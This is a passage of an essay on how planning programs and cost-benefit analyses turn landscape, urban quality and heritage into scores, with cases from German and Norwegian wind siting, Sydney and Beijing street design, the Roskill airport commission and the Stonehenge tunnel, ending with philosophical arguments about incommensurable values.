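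The weights are another difficulty. Weinand and colleagues used only weights of 0 or 1, so most of their plans minimise a single criterion. For the plans that minimise all three, they first rescaled the criteria so that each had the same average across the candidate sites. This makes the weights equal in one sense, but it also makes them depend on which sites are candidates. Removing the most scenic sites would lower average scenicness, and each remaining point of scenicness would then count for more.

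The researchers left the choice of better weights to future surveys of experts, though they doubt that experts could ever agree on them. Even without weights, the Pareto front shows how much a given improvement in scenicness costs, so people can argue about whether it is worth the price. *The Cost of Undisturbed Landscapes* (Wehrle and Schmidt, 2020) similarly estimates the cost of replacing wind turbines with solar panels in Austria.

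### Keeping turbines out of sight

A planner who doubts that ratings can be added up can use them only to rule sites out. Only the order of the ratings then matters, so squaring them does not change which sites are excluded. *Quantifying the trade-offs between renewable energy visibility and system costs* (Tsani, Pelser et al., 2025) uses the German scores in this way. It also corrects another weakness of the earlier model, which scored the land under a turbine even though people may see the turbine from many kilometres away.

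Calculating what is visible from every possible turbine site would be impractical for a whole country, so Tsani and colleagues started from viewpoints instead. They took 357,588 viewpoints, one for each square kilometre of Germany, and used an elevation map to find every place within 11 km where a turbine with a hub 130 metres high would be visible. They did the same for solar farms within 7.5 km. They then excluded turbines and solar farms from places where they would be visible from any viewpoint above a chosen level of scenicness, and calculated the cheapest way for Germany to reach net-zero emissions by 2045.

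Hiding turbines and solar farms from Germany's most scenic viewpoints, those at level 9, removes 10% of the country's onshore wind potential and does not affect the cost of the energy system. Some of the excluded sites have poor wind anyway. Hiding them from every viewpoint at level 5 or above leaves only 3 of the 398 GW of onshore wind potential. Germany would then have to rely on offshore wind, imported hydrogen and solar panels on nearly every suitable roof, and its energy sector would cost up to 38% more in 2045. The stricter plan would also concentrate turbines in the few places that are out of sight, which conflicts with sharing them evenly among regions.

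These results depend on the distance beyond which a turbine is assumed to have no impact. The researchers chose a value near the low end of the range in earlier studies, and a longer distance would rule out more land. They also note that some people like the look of turbines, and that a vocal minority often leads the opposition.

Exclusions add up quickly, even when each seems reasonable. In Norway, *Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition* (2025) found that ruling out the types of landscape where young people opposed turbines cut the potential for onshore wind from 371 to 180 GW. *Balancing Act* (2025) found that combined protections for nature, wildlife, neighbours and the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the north, cut Norway's potential from 580 GW to less than 4 GW.

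### Seabirds and offshore wind

In *Seabird-Aware Multi-Objective Offshore Wind Capacity Allocation*, Taouk, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared exclusion zones with a graded score when planning wind farms off Gippsland in south-eastern Australia. They divided the sea into 7,406 possible sites of one square kilometre each and scored each one for seabird exposure by how likely observers are to detect several species there. Their program minimises construction cost and total exposure and maximises capacity, adjusted for wind speed. Like Weinand and colleagues, they put limits on some criteria and minimised another, which produced 178 plans on an approximate Pareto front.

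At all but the lowest of 16 capacity levels, the program could reduce exposure by 23% to 44% while raising costs by 0.8% to 6.1%. The first 10% to 20% of the reduction raised costs by less than 1%, and each further step cost more. At the lowest level, a 48% reduction raised costs by 76%.

The researchers then tried exclusion zones. Allowing turbines only in the 5% of cells with the lowest exposure reduced total exposure by 30.1% and raised costs by 37.6%. The program that used the graded scores achieved at least the same reduction while raising costs by 1.4%. The strict rule performed so badly because it excluded the windier cells. A looser rule that allowed the lowest 15% of cells reduced exposure by 42.1% and raised costs by only 2.7%, and none of the optimised plans in the comparison had both lower exposure and lower costs. A well-chosen threshold can therefore work about as well as a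 graded score, but the planner may have to try many thresholds to find it.

Seabird exposure is better suited to addition than scenicness is. The scores are averages of probabilities, which have a true zero, so their sum is the number of developed cells in which observers would expect to detect a typical species. Squaring the scores would lose that meaning. But the scores don't measure harm to birds. The formula counts a cell's full score whether the cell holds 3.3 MW of turbines or 20.2 MW, so the program can add turbines to a developed cell without increasing its exposure score, even if they kill more birds. Taouk and colleagues also gave every species the same weight, so a cell where observers often see a threatened species counts no more than one where they see a common species equally often.

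## Generating districts and streets from measures of urban quality

The wind models place one kind of object. A program that redesigns a city centre selects buildings to demolish, roads to close and places to plant trees, and people will walk through the result every day. Researchers have tried two kinds of objective function. One scores how a street looks to pedestrians, and the other scores how close homes are to schools, shops and parks.

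### A recipe for a beautiful street

For *A data-driven multi-objective approach to improving the quality of the urban space*, Makki, Mathers and colleagues (2025) photographed streets in 13 parts of Sydney from a pedestrian's viewpoint and asked people online to rate the photographs as good, neutral or bad for safety, comfort, beauty, ambience and character. The survey drew 4,791 responses from 236 people, about half of whom lived abroad.

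Two image-recognition programs then measured what the photographs showed. Nine features were associated with high or low ratings: shade, visible sky, shrubs, trees, seating, varied paving, building fronts open to the public, modern façades and traditional façades. The researchers used these to work out a target mix for each quality. The mixes conflict because places rated safe tended to have many traditional buildings, while those rated beautiful tended to have few. The researchers found no clear pattern for character, probably because respondents understood the word in different ways, so they dropped it.

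The test site was a 350 by 625 metre area around the Queen Victoria Building in central Sydney. An evolutionary algorithm could demolish buildings next to lanes if they were under 70 metres tall and had no heritage protection. It could also close as many as three roads to traffic and choose the planting, paving, seats and façades. A fixed rule added twice the demolished floor space on top of the remaining buildings.

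For each of the four remaining qualities, the algorithm calculated how far a design was from the target share of each feature and added up the weighted differences, so a perfect match scored zero. A design therefore lost points for having too many trees as well as too few. This prevents the kind of runaway optimisation that made generated images garish, but it also pulls every design towards the same mix of features.

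The algorithm kept the four scores separate and produced 5,000 designs in about ten hours. The researchers narrowed the Pareto front to 25 designs, which looked much alike, and used weighted sums to pick one. In the first round, the nine features counted twice as much as extra measures such as how well the streets connect. The winning design has two more pedestrian streets than the current site, a chain of new plazas, 2,305 square metres more green space and about 170 more trees.

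The researchers scored the existing streets the same way. Among all the generated designs, the present site would be in the 33rd percentile for beauty and the 44th for safety, while the winning design is in the 99th and 92nd. The algorithm improved the scores, but nobody knows whether people would find the new streets more beautiful or feel safer in them. The targets come from correlations across 13 places. Traditional façades may have looked safe because they stood in busy, well-kept streets. If so, putting similar façades elsewhere would raise the safety score without making anyone feel safer.

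Makki and colleagues acknowledge that they never showed the resulting design to the people they had surveyed. They found that the colours in renderings of the design closely matched those in the two top-rated photographs. But the team had made those renderings by generating many images with Stable Diffusion, choosing the ones they liked and combining the best parts, so the match may partly reflect their own taste.

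They also warn that the method could produce "generic" places, because every design must meet the same numbers. Character is the quality most likely to prevent that, but they left it out. People may disagree about a street's character because it depends on what the street means to them, which a photograph may not show.

### Services within 500 metres

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, avoided the question of how streets look. Their program, developed at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scores land use by a weighted sum:

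α × service + ecology

- Service is the share of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that residents can meet within 500 metres of home in a straight line, averaged over all residential zones.
- Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or other open space.
- α is the weight on service.

A separate score for new roads combines their density, connectivity and spacing.

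Suppose a district has two residential zones. The first is close to four of the five kinds of facility and the second to two, so the service score is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.6. If the second zone's nearest school is 900 metres away, moving the school to 510 metres away makes the walk much shorter but doesn't change the score. Moving it 20 metres closer, to 490, raises the score to 0.7, provided the first zone loses nothing. The score also leaves out how many people live in each zone, how many pupils the school can take and whether a motorway lies between the zone and the school.

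The program places one facility at a time and receives a score only when the land-use plan is complete. After reinforcement learning on over a million plans, it competed against eight professional planners on two neighbourhoods in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. All started from the same conditions and had to meet the same requirements, such as the number of schools.

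| Neighbourhood and measure | Average planner | Best planner | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, service | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Huilongguan, ecology | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Dahongmen, service | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dahongmen, ecology | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The program matched or beat every planner on both measures. But it had learned to raise these measures over a million plans, while the planners worked from experience and may have cared about things the formula leaves out.

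The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* reports that the program had put schools next to hospitals, which planners avoid for the sake of the pupils' health. Adding a constraint against this left the service score at 0.64 and raised the ecology score from 0.71 to 0.75. The program had broken the rule only because neither the score nor the constraints included it. Experienced planners can list dozens or even hundreds of such rules, and most of the experiments left them out.

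Zheng and colleagues also left out beauty, land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They argue that suitable adaptations can handle such issues, and they are clearly right about a rule for schools and hospitals. Gentrification is harder to handle because it depends on how rents change after the plan is built. A new park raises the ecology score by the same amount whether current tenants stay or have to leave.

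To test judgements that their formula doesn't capture, the researchers asked 100 designers with postgraduate-level training to compare ten pairs of plans without knowing which came from the program. In Huilongguan the program's plan won all five comparisons, with between 57 and 85 votes. In Dahongmen the votes split almost evenly, and no plan got more than 57. For this test, people had first sketched where the main centres and axes should go, and both the program and the human designers filled in the rest. The result is better evidence for dividing the work between people and the program than for the formula alone. The judges were also designers looking at land-use maps, not residents.

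### Planners that use language models

Systems from 2025 and 2026 that use language models have changed the search method more than the objective. In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads the files for a task, writes a plan, runs a scoring program and revises the plan. They tested it on allocating land, adding roads and siting charging stations, each at three sizes, and it had the best average score in eight of the nine settings. Some of the leads were tiny, such as 0.402 compared with 0.396 for an older search method on small land-allocation tasks. The agent's main advantage is that it can work on different tasks without a redesign, but it still maximises a fixed score under fixed constraints.

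*Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) argues that planning needs systems that can apply principles of equity and challenge unjust patterns in past decisions instead of copying them. Yet its formal definition has the system maximise a weighted sum subject to hard constraints, with weights supplied by stakeholders. The new element is a chain of reasoning that people can check. This could help residents see why a plan was chosen, but it doesn't remove the need for someone to choose the weights.

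*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set some of the goals. The model takes data on residents' ages and incomes and a requested planning style, and proposes how much land each use should get. A reinforcement learner then decides where each use goes. The paper evaluates the plans on economy, equity and satisfaction as well as service and ecology.

The equity term measures the distance from each residential area to its nearest school, and gives a better score when the gap between the longest and shortest distances is smaller. It does the same for hospitals. Suppose one area is 200 metres from a school and another is 900 metres away. Moving the school so that the distances are 600 and 900 metres narrows the gap from 700 to 300 metres, so the equity score improves although nobody is closer to a school. The self-driving car's formula had the same levelling-down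 problem. The service term may offset it, but only when a move crosses that term's distance limit.

The satisfaction scores come from language models playing different stakeholders. Yong and colleagues report higher satisfaction than earlier methods achieved, but language models match people poorly in economic games, which is a reason to check such scores with real residents. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a related system from 2024 in which simulated residents discuss how to allocate land.

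*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models against professional judgement. The models did better on analysis than on factual recall, and had persistent trouble with local regulations and conflicts between values. Such results may date quickly, since the best 2026 model scored about 27% higher than the best 2025 one on *PlanBench-V* (2026), a test of interpreting planning maps. Deng and colleagues also argue that planning decisions get part of their legitimacy from the public deliberation behind them, which a more capable model can't supply on its own.

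### Where residents disagree

The Sydney targets and the Beijing formula each apply one standard to everybody. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, examines how far residents agree on a standard.

In one study, 12 people assessed 20 Montréal streets, shown from 60 viewpoints, for inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality. The study compared residents who already knew the streets with newcomers. In another, 28 residents gave interviews and then rated and ranked street images, partly in small groups. People agreed more about some qualities that are easy to see in a picture than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion reduced disagreement on some criteria but did not end it. The samples are too small to show how common such disagreement is, even in Montréal.

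A larger project better shows how often people have no clear preference. Over two years, Mushkani worked with 30 community organisations to collect 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, on six criteria drawn from 634 concepts that the communities had defined. Mushkani used these to tune Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the image generator. Residents then compared the tuned and original versions 2,100 times. They favoured the tuned version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times.

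A developer who discarded the neutral answers would report that people preferred the tuned generator 70% of the time. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each version gives 60%. Neither figure shows that residents had no preference in more than half of the cases. Mushkani argues that a city should use neutral answers to inform public decisions instead of forcing them into an optimisation. That seems right, but a neutral answer could mean that both images were good, both were bad or the question made no sense, and the city would have to ask which.

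The thesis proposes that cities keep a register of values and logs of disagreement, so that conflicting judgements are recorded instead of being discarded as noise. It also treats a scoring system as something a city commissions, reviews and recommissions, as it does a street. What the system measures then becomes a planning decision that people can challenge, rather than a default that a software supplier sets. If Sydney had worked this way, residents would have had a say in whether to drop character. They might also have asked why half of the ratings came from people who lived abroad, since learned scores reflect the taste of whoever supplies the ratings.

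A council can build only one version of a street, but it can take disagreement into account when choosing which. Suppose two groups of equal size rate two designs. Both groups give the first design 6, while the second gets 9 from one group and 3 from the other. The averages are equal, so a program that maximises the average ranks the designs equally. If each group's rating is a separate criterion, both designs are on the Pareto front and the council can see which group would lose from the second. Mushkani's model Street Review, which predicts how different social groups would judge a street, could supply such ratings. It has mapped Montréal from about 45,000 images, though Mushkani warns in the thesis that images alone leave out part of what matters.

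Residents can also generate designs themselves. *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in which 14 residents, working with designers and AI specialists, wrote about 440 prompts for images of parks, plazas and streets. The images helped people exchange and refine ideas. But many looked polished and detached from Montréal, and the generator did poorly at showing local architecture and the needs of people with reduced mobility. If a resident asks for a ramp and gets a generic plaza without one, a score trained on people's choices between such images would miss that preference.

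### Broken streets that score well

A 2026 review found 52 publications that used machine learning to generate new urban designs. Many used automatic measures of how closely the generated images resembled real ones. In some, people judged the results. Some measured performance, such as walking distance, and others presented a few examples with little or no evaluation.

The reviewers tested these automatic measures on about 500 map images of real neighbourhoods. They damaged one set of copies by removing sections of road, creating dead ends and shifting buildings, and only rotated or mirrored a second set. Rotating a neighbourhood changes which rooms get the sun, but it leaves the streets connected. Yet on every measure of distance, the damaged maps were closer to the originals than the rotated ones were.

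Measures that compare individual pixels wrongly favour damaged street maps over rotated ones, because rotation moves almost every pixel while a missing road changes only a few. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images by features that a neural network detects, favoured the damaged maps even more strongly, although it should have been more reliable. Its network was trained on ordinary photographs and interprets street maps poorly. Results improved when the reviewers substituted a network trained to find roads in aerial images and trained it further to recognise valid layouts.

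Vision-language models also judged the maps. Gemini 1.5 preferred the intact plan in about 70% of pairs and the damaged one in 0.7%, but several other models often rated the two equal. When asked for a quality score from 1 to 10, most models gave similar scores to intact and damaged plans. They did much better when prompted to count specific faults, such as breaks in the road network. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the reviewers found that newer versions also improved the results. A count of faults is also easier to audit than an overall impression, because a planner can look for each missing road.

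*Generative AI for urban planning* (2026) uses a more direct check. Its generator, DualControlNet, draws land-use maps to meet targets for density and diversity of uses, and the researchers measure the same quantities on the finished maps. The maps met the targets in Chicago and Orlando. This check detects when a generator misses its targets, but a district that meets both can still be an unpleasant place to live.

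### Leaving beauty to the designer

A planning system can optimise what is easy to measure and leave the rest, including beauty, to a person. *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024) studied this division of labour in a laboratory. Thirty-four participants worked on designs with both quantitative and qualitative objectives, with and without generative design tools.

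Designs made with the tools looked more varied and covered more of the range of possible trade-offs between the objectives, though more varied designs aren't necessarily more beautiful. Participants said they could leave the quantitative objective to the tool and concentrate on the qualitative ones. However, an earlier account of the experiment reports that designs made without the tools did significantly better on that quantitative objective.

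In *Socio-Sustainable Architectural Design Through Ethical Implementation*, Netser, Cochran Hameen and Tang (2025) worry that buildings will lack essential qualities if generative tools omit the social, cultural and ethical values that architects usually consider. They hope to quantify those values. Leaving them to a designer avoids a bad proxy, but it makes the result depend on the designer's taste. That may be acceptable for a chair, but a district's residents have to live with the designer's choice.

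The designer's freedom also depends on which plans the program keeps. The 25 finalists in Sydney were so similar that the designer had little to choose between. A council that wants people to judge beauty could set the program to keep plans that look different from one another and score within, say, 5% of the best on services and green space, and then ask residents which they prefer.

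## Putting a price on Stonehenge and on a Norman church

The designers of the Beijing program chose the weight on service themselves. Governments have used cost-benefit analysis to decide on roads, dams and airports since long before generative software existed. It lists the effects of each option, converts as many as possible into money and adds them up. This is a weighted sum in which each effect's weight is its price, and the weights seem less arbitrary because they come from prices.

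Many effects have no market price, because nobody buys or sells things like a quiet evening or Stonehenge. The analyst can leave them out of the sum or estimate what they are worth to people. British officials faced this choice over a twelfth-century church that stood in the way of an airport, and again over a congested road that runs past Stonehenge.

### One currency for everything

An appraisal of a large project often covers 60 years and gives less weight to later effects. If B(t) and C(t) are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, the project's net present value is

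sum over all years of (B(t) − C(t)) / (1 + r)^t

At the UK Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5%, a benefit of £100 in 30 years counts as £36 today. The benefit–cost ratio divides the discounted benefits by the discounted costs. National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, says publicly that it can use the ratio to compare options.

The ratio of benefits to costs and the net value can rank projects differently. A scheme that costs £10 million and brings benefits of £30 million has a ratio of 3 and a net value of £20 million. One that costs £100 million and brings benefits of £150 million has a ratio of 1.5 but a net value of £50 million. A department with a fixed budget and many small schemes to choose from has reason to prefer the ratio, while one choosing a single airport site should look at the net value.

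Economists usually justify the method by saying that if the net value is positive, the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, though they don't have to do so. As with house prices near wind turbines, a nuisance tends to count for more when the people affected are richer, unless the analyst corrects for income.

The method is still in regular use. According to The Kew Society's *A Briefing on Building a 3rd Runway at Heathrow. Part 2* (2025), Heathrow's consultant put the net present value of a third runway at £24.7 billion over 60 years. In 2015 the government's Airports Commission used the same general approach and got £11.8 billion, which the society converts to about £18 billion in 2025 prices. Careful analysts can reach very different totals even when they put a price on everything they count.

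### The Roskill Commission

In the late 1960s the British government expected Heathrow to run out of capacity by 1970 and wanted to expand Stansted, in Essex. According to the historian Duncan Needham, the Council on Tribunals ruled that the latest Stansted proposal needed a new planning inquiry because it realigned the runways. Instead of holding one, the government appointed a commission under the judge Eustace Roskill to decide when London would need a third airport and where it should go.

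The Commission started with 78 sites, cut them to 29 and then examined four in detail, according to the encyclopedia article *Commission on the Third London Airport*. The shortlist, which left out Stansted, had three inland sites (Cublington in Buckinghamshire, Nuthampstead in Hertfordshire and Thurleigh in Bedfordshire) and one on the Essex coast, Foulness.

Most of an airport's benefits would be much the same wherever it was built, so the analysis mainly compared costs, including construction, passengers' journeys and noise. The researchers estimated the cost of noise from its effect on house prices. They also included the cost of moving and the value many people place on their home beyond its sale price.

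Suppose noise lowers the price of a house by £1,000, moving costs £300, and the owner values the house at £700 more than the market does. Leaving would cost the owner £2,000. An owner who would accept £1,200 to put up with the noise stays, and the analysis counts £1,200. An owner who would need £3,000 leaves, and the analysis counts only the £2,000 cost of leaving.

Some householders told the researchers that no sum would compensate them for losing their home. The geographer John Adams, a persistent critic of the Commission, emphasized these answers because a single infinite cost would rule out any site where such a person lived. The researchers had to replace these answers with finite sums to calculate a total.

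The Commission recommended Cublington. Its conclusions, reprinted in Rainham History's *Diary of Third London Airport at Foulness January 1971 Action Forum*, reject Foulness partly because passengers and airlines would avoid it and keep using Heathrow and Gatwick. An airport on an empty coast would disturb few people, but it would also do little to reduce noise at the existing airports if they stayed as busy as before. Critics of the Commission often underrate this argument.

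One member, the planner Colin Buchanan, dissented. He thought an airport at any of the inland sites would be an environmental disaster and wanted it built at Foulness. David Boyle (2015) reports Buchanan's verdict that the Commission was excellent but "just got the small matter of the site wrong".

*HL Deb 22 February 1971 vol 315 cc848-918* (Hansard, 1971) records a speaker citing Dr Burns, who led the planning team for south-east England. Burns had told the Commission that cost-benefit techniques were not yet good enough for a decision on a regional scale. On the same day, Lord Molson, chairman of the Council for the Protection of Rural England, reminded the House of Lords that his organisation opposed every inland site (Hansard, 1971).

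In April 1971 the government chose Foulness. A Labour government abandoned that scheme in July 1974, according to Needham's timeline of the affair, and Stansted eventually became London's third airport. Refining the prices could not have led the Commission to recommend Stansted in 1970, because it compared only the four sites on its list. A generative program that discards a site early also cannot recommend it, whatever its objective function.

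Ministers gave more weight to the countryside than the Commission had in its calculation, and they also faced well-organised campaigners in Buckinghamshire. Both could explain why the government chose Foulness, so its decision doesn't show that the Commission added up its costs wrongly.

### The church and its fire insurance

An airport at Cublington would have meant demolishing the Norman church at Stewkley. According to Boyle, nobody on the Commission's team knew how to price the church, someone jokingly suggested the sum it was insured for against fire, everyone laughed, and the story reached the newspapers. Other writers have retold the joke as the researchers' actual method, and that version is the best-known story about the Commission.

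The Commission's conclusions don't rest on any such figure. They list the loss of the church, along with noise and other damage to the Vale of Aylesbury, among the "harsh sacrifices" that choosing Cublington would require. The Commission therefore recognised the loss as serious but accepted it for the airport's advantages. People who object to the demolition can fairly object to that judgement without relying on the insurance story.

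Fire insurance would in any case have been a poor proxy. It covers the cost of putting up a similar building, which is roughly what a congregation needs after a fire, but a new church in the Norman style wouldn't be 800 years old. The insured sum would also have been tiny compared with the other costs of an airport, so including it would have had almost no effect on the total or on the choice of site.

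### Asking people what they would pay

By the 1990s economists had a more serious way to price such things, called contingent valuation. Researchers describe a change to a sample of people and ask the most they would pay to have it, often through their taxes. They multiply the average answer by the size of the population. Unlike the judgments of beauty in the German scenery survey, these answers show how much other spending people would give up for a landscape, and they are in the same unit as the cost of a road.

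The Art Newspaper (1999) describes an early survey of this kind about Stonehenge. English Heritage, which manages the site, wanted objective evidence that the British public cared about the stones' surroundings. The article argues that willingness to pay is a more powerful measure than general questions about attitudes, because it makes people consider their limited income.

The most important survey came after the government announced in 2014 that it would put the A303, a busy road that passes close to the stones, into a tunnel. The consultancy Simetrica surveyed visitors, road users and the general public. People chose from a card how much extra tax they would pay for three years to have the road removed, according to TransportXtra's *Stonehenge and the billion pound stated preference survey*. The survey, reported in *The heritage value of Stonehenge tunnel* (2017), covered only the value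 of quieter surroundings, greater tranquillity, a better view and a landscape no longer divided by the road. It excluded other effects, such as faster journeys, so that the appraisal would not count them twice.

The report subtracted the compensation that opponents of the change would need from the amounts that supporters would pay, which left a net benefit of £1.3 billion (95% confidence interval £1.1 billion to £1.4 billion). That is about £48 for each of the UK's roughly 27 million households, or £16 a year for three years. It isn't an absurd amount for a household to spend on the country's most famous prehistoric monument, but people who give such answers know they won't actually be taxed.

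Economists have argued about such answers for decades. In a well-known American study, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have been expressing concern for birds rather than valuing a particular number of them. In 1993 a panel for the US government, co-chaired by Kenneth Arrow, concluded that contingent valuation could still give useful estimates if researchers followed strict rules. One rule was to ask people whether they would vote for a measure at a stated price. The Stonehenge survey instead had people choose from several amounts on a card, which requires less of a decision.

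### From 31p to £1.15

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, sets out the official business case in its review *Improving the A303 between Amesbury and Berwick Down* (2019).

| Effect of the scheme | Value (£ million, 2010 prices, discounted) |
|---|---|
| Faster journeys | 370 |
| More reliable journeys | 61 |
| Wider economic effects | 35 |
| Indirect tax revenue | 86 |
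| Fewer accidents | 4 |
| Vehicle operating costs | −82 |
| Greenhouse gases | −86 |
| Delays during construction and maintenance | −35 |
| Heritage, to visitors | 18 |
| Heritage, to road users | 37 |
| Heritage, to the general population | 900 |
| Total benefits | 1,307 |
| Cost of the scheme | 1,136 |

Without the three heritage rows, the benefits come to £353 million and the ratio of benefits to costs is 0.31. Opponents of the tunnel calculated a similar ratio, 0.29. With heritage included, the ratio is 1.15. The heritage values from the survey therefore made up 73% of the benefits and raised the total from well below the scheme's costs to just above them.

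The heritage benefit of £955 million here is consistent with the survey's £1.3 billion. If the survey's figure is in 2016 prices, discounting it over six years at 3.5% and removing about 10% inflation gives roughly £960 million.

About 94% of the heritage benefit comes from the general population. Most of these people would rarely see the improved view, but there are so many of them that the small amounts they would each pay add up to far more than the visitors' total. The auditors report that the scheme would stop covering its costs if heritage benefits fell by £239 million in 2016 prices. That is roughly equivalent to a typical household being willing to pay £13 a year for three years instead of £16.

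Even the low end of the survey's confidence interval, £1.1 billion, would leave the scheme just above that threshold. But the interval allows only for differences between samples, not for the possibility that people name larger sums in a survey than they would actually pay, which was the Department for Transport's main worry. In October 2018 the department suggested that the heritage figure might be too high. Highways England (now National Highways) tested how far the result changed under other assumptions, and the department accepted the business case in April 2019.

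The National Audit Office thought it sensible to count heritage benefits for a road through a World Heritage Site, but called them "inherently uncertain". Its head at the time, Amyas Morse, described the tunnel as "only just value for money" on the department's own figures and expected its costs to rise. The department had estimated that its road programme as a whole could return £7 for every £1 spent.

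The ratio also depends on how effects are classified. The business case counts extra greenhouse gases, vehicle costs and delays as negative benefits. With heritage excluded, counting them as costs instead would raise the ratio from 0.31 to 0.42 but leave the net loss at £783 million.

The survey's main effect was to lift the scheme out of the Department for Transport's "poor" category, where officials would have found it harder to defend, and into the "low" category, with a ratio of 1.15. The survey did not get the tunnel approved. The government had committed itself to a tunnel more than two years before the survey report appeared, and the auditors criticised it for announcing a design before comparing the options. The department's *A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down (Highways England)* (2019) lets work proceed because of benefits outside the ratio, such as growth in the South West and a promise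 to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to remove the road from around the stones.

### The tunnel people were not asked about

The tunnel would have been 3.3 kilometres long, shorter than the World Heritage Site is wide. At its western end the road would have come out into a deep cutting inside the site. Estates Gazette's *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* reports that the five planning inspectors who examined the scheme found it would cause substantial harm to the site and recommended refusal. The transport secretary disagreed and approved the scheme in November 2020.

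The transport professor Phil Goodwin argues in *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin* that the inspectors' finding changes what the survey means, whether or not the finding was right. People had said what they would pay for a project that removed the sight and sound of the road, but not for one that did this near the stones while permanently damaging another part of the site. TransportXtra similarly complains that the appraisal contains no estimate of the damage from the tunnel entrances and cuttings to set against the benefit.

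The most serious fault in the valuation seems to be that it priced the improvement to the monument's surroundings but not the damage, so the damage counted as zero in the total. Better survey technique would not have corrected this, but a second survey could have described the cuttings and asked again. After the inspectors reported, someone asked in a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, whether the survey had been repeated. The Stonehenge Alliance, which campaigned against the tunnel, claims that the inspectors discredited the heritage benefit altogether.

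The High Court quashed the approval in July 2021. The government approved the scheme again in July 2023, and a judge refused campaigners permission to challenge that decision in February 2024, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary* (2024). The campaigners appealed. On 29 July 2024 a new government cancelled the scheme for lack of money.

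The Department for Transport's *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023* (2026) withdrew the planning consent in March 2026. Of the 236 people and organisations that responded to the proposal, 181 supported revoking the consent and 49 objected. The department said that the scheme had no realistic prospect of funding and that the consent was preventing other uses of the land. IoTA's *Planning consent revoked for Stonehenge tunnel* (2026) reports that the government had spent £179.2 million by then.

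The public said they would pay a total of £1.3 billion in extra tax for a better Stonehenge, but no government ever proposed to collect it. A heritage benefit in a business case brings in no money, so it competes with hospitals and schools for funds based only on what people said they would pay.

### The small-improvement test

The objections so far concern the accuracy of the price. Some philosophers argue that for certain choices there is no correct price. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test for such a case is to improve one option slightly.

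Suppose a minister compares building the tunnel with keeping the surface road and spending the same money on hospitals, and after long thought can't say that either is better. Nor are the two options equally good. Suppose a contractor then offers to build the tunnel for £1 million less. The cheaper tunnel is clearly better than the original one, so if the original were exactly as good as the hospitals, the cheaper one would be better than the hospitals. But a minister who was torn before will almost certainly still be torn.

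No function that gives each option a number can represent the minister's view. Given any two numbers, the first is larger, the second is larger, or they are equal, and the minister's view fits none of these cases. In the business case, by contrast, if heritage were worth exactly £783 million, the tunnel would tie with doing nothing, and a saving of £1 million would make the tunnel the better option.

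One reply is that one option may be better, and the minister merely lacks the information or reflection that would show which. Ruth Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely, such as someone deciding whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to them. The person has tasted both and nobody else knows better, yet making the tea slightly more fragrant need not settle the choice. John Broome offers another explanation, that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that the tunnel is better. That would preserve the idea of a single scale, but the exchange rate between heritage and hospitals would be indefinite over some range, and an analyst who entered £955 million would still be more precise than the facts allow.

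Chang and Raz disagree about what follows. Chang says such options can be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument, applied to Stewkley, would start with a demolition that saves one driver ten seconds, which is clearly worse than keeping the church. If the time saved then grows one second at a time, it is hard to believe that any single second could make the two options incomparable. Demolition therefore remains comparable with keeping the church at every step, including those where neither seems better and the small-improvement test rules out a tie. Critics distrust this argument because it resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. But it fits the way people deliberate, since a minister who is torn over Stonehenge doesn't usually feel that the question is meaningless.

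Raz argues that reason can fail to settle such cases, leaving either choice open. He also argues that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them properly. Someone might take a job abroad that means months away from a spouse, yet be insulted by a stranger's offer of cash for the same separation. That reaction is not a miscalculation. People who refuse to name a price for a church may likewise be reporting accurately how they value it, and an analyst who replaces their answer with a large finite number has changed what they said. What the building stands for may explain their refusal, but the refusal alone makes it hard to add up values in money.

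In "The Costs of Tragedy" (2000), Martha Nussbaum separates the obvious question, which is what we should do, from the tragic question, which is whether any available option is free of serious wrongdoing. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis can help with the first but argues that it can hide the second. If the airport at Cublington really is the best choice, a positive total answers the obvious question but includes the loss of the church only as a deduction. Asking the tragic question would make the planners admit that they owe something to the people of Stewkley, and might prompt them to look for a layout that spares the church. The Commission partly made this admission when it wrote of harsh sacrifices. A total alone can't convey that obligation, but a program could report separately that its best plan still violates a value, as the hospital robot's planner does.

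### Every choice implies a price

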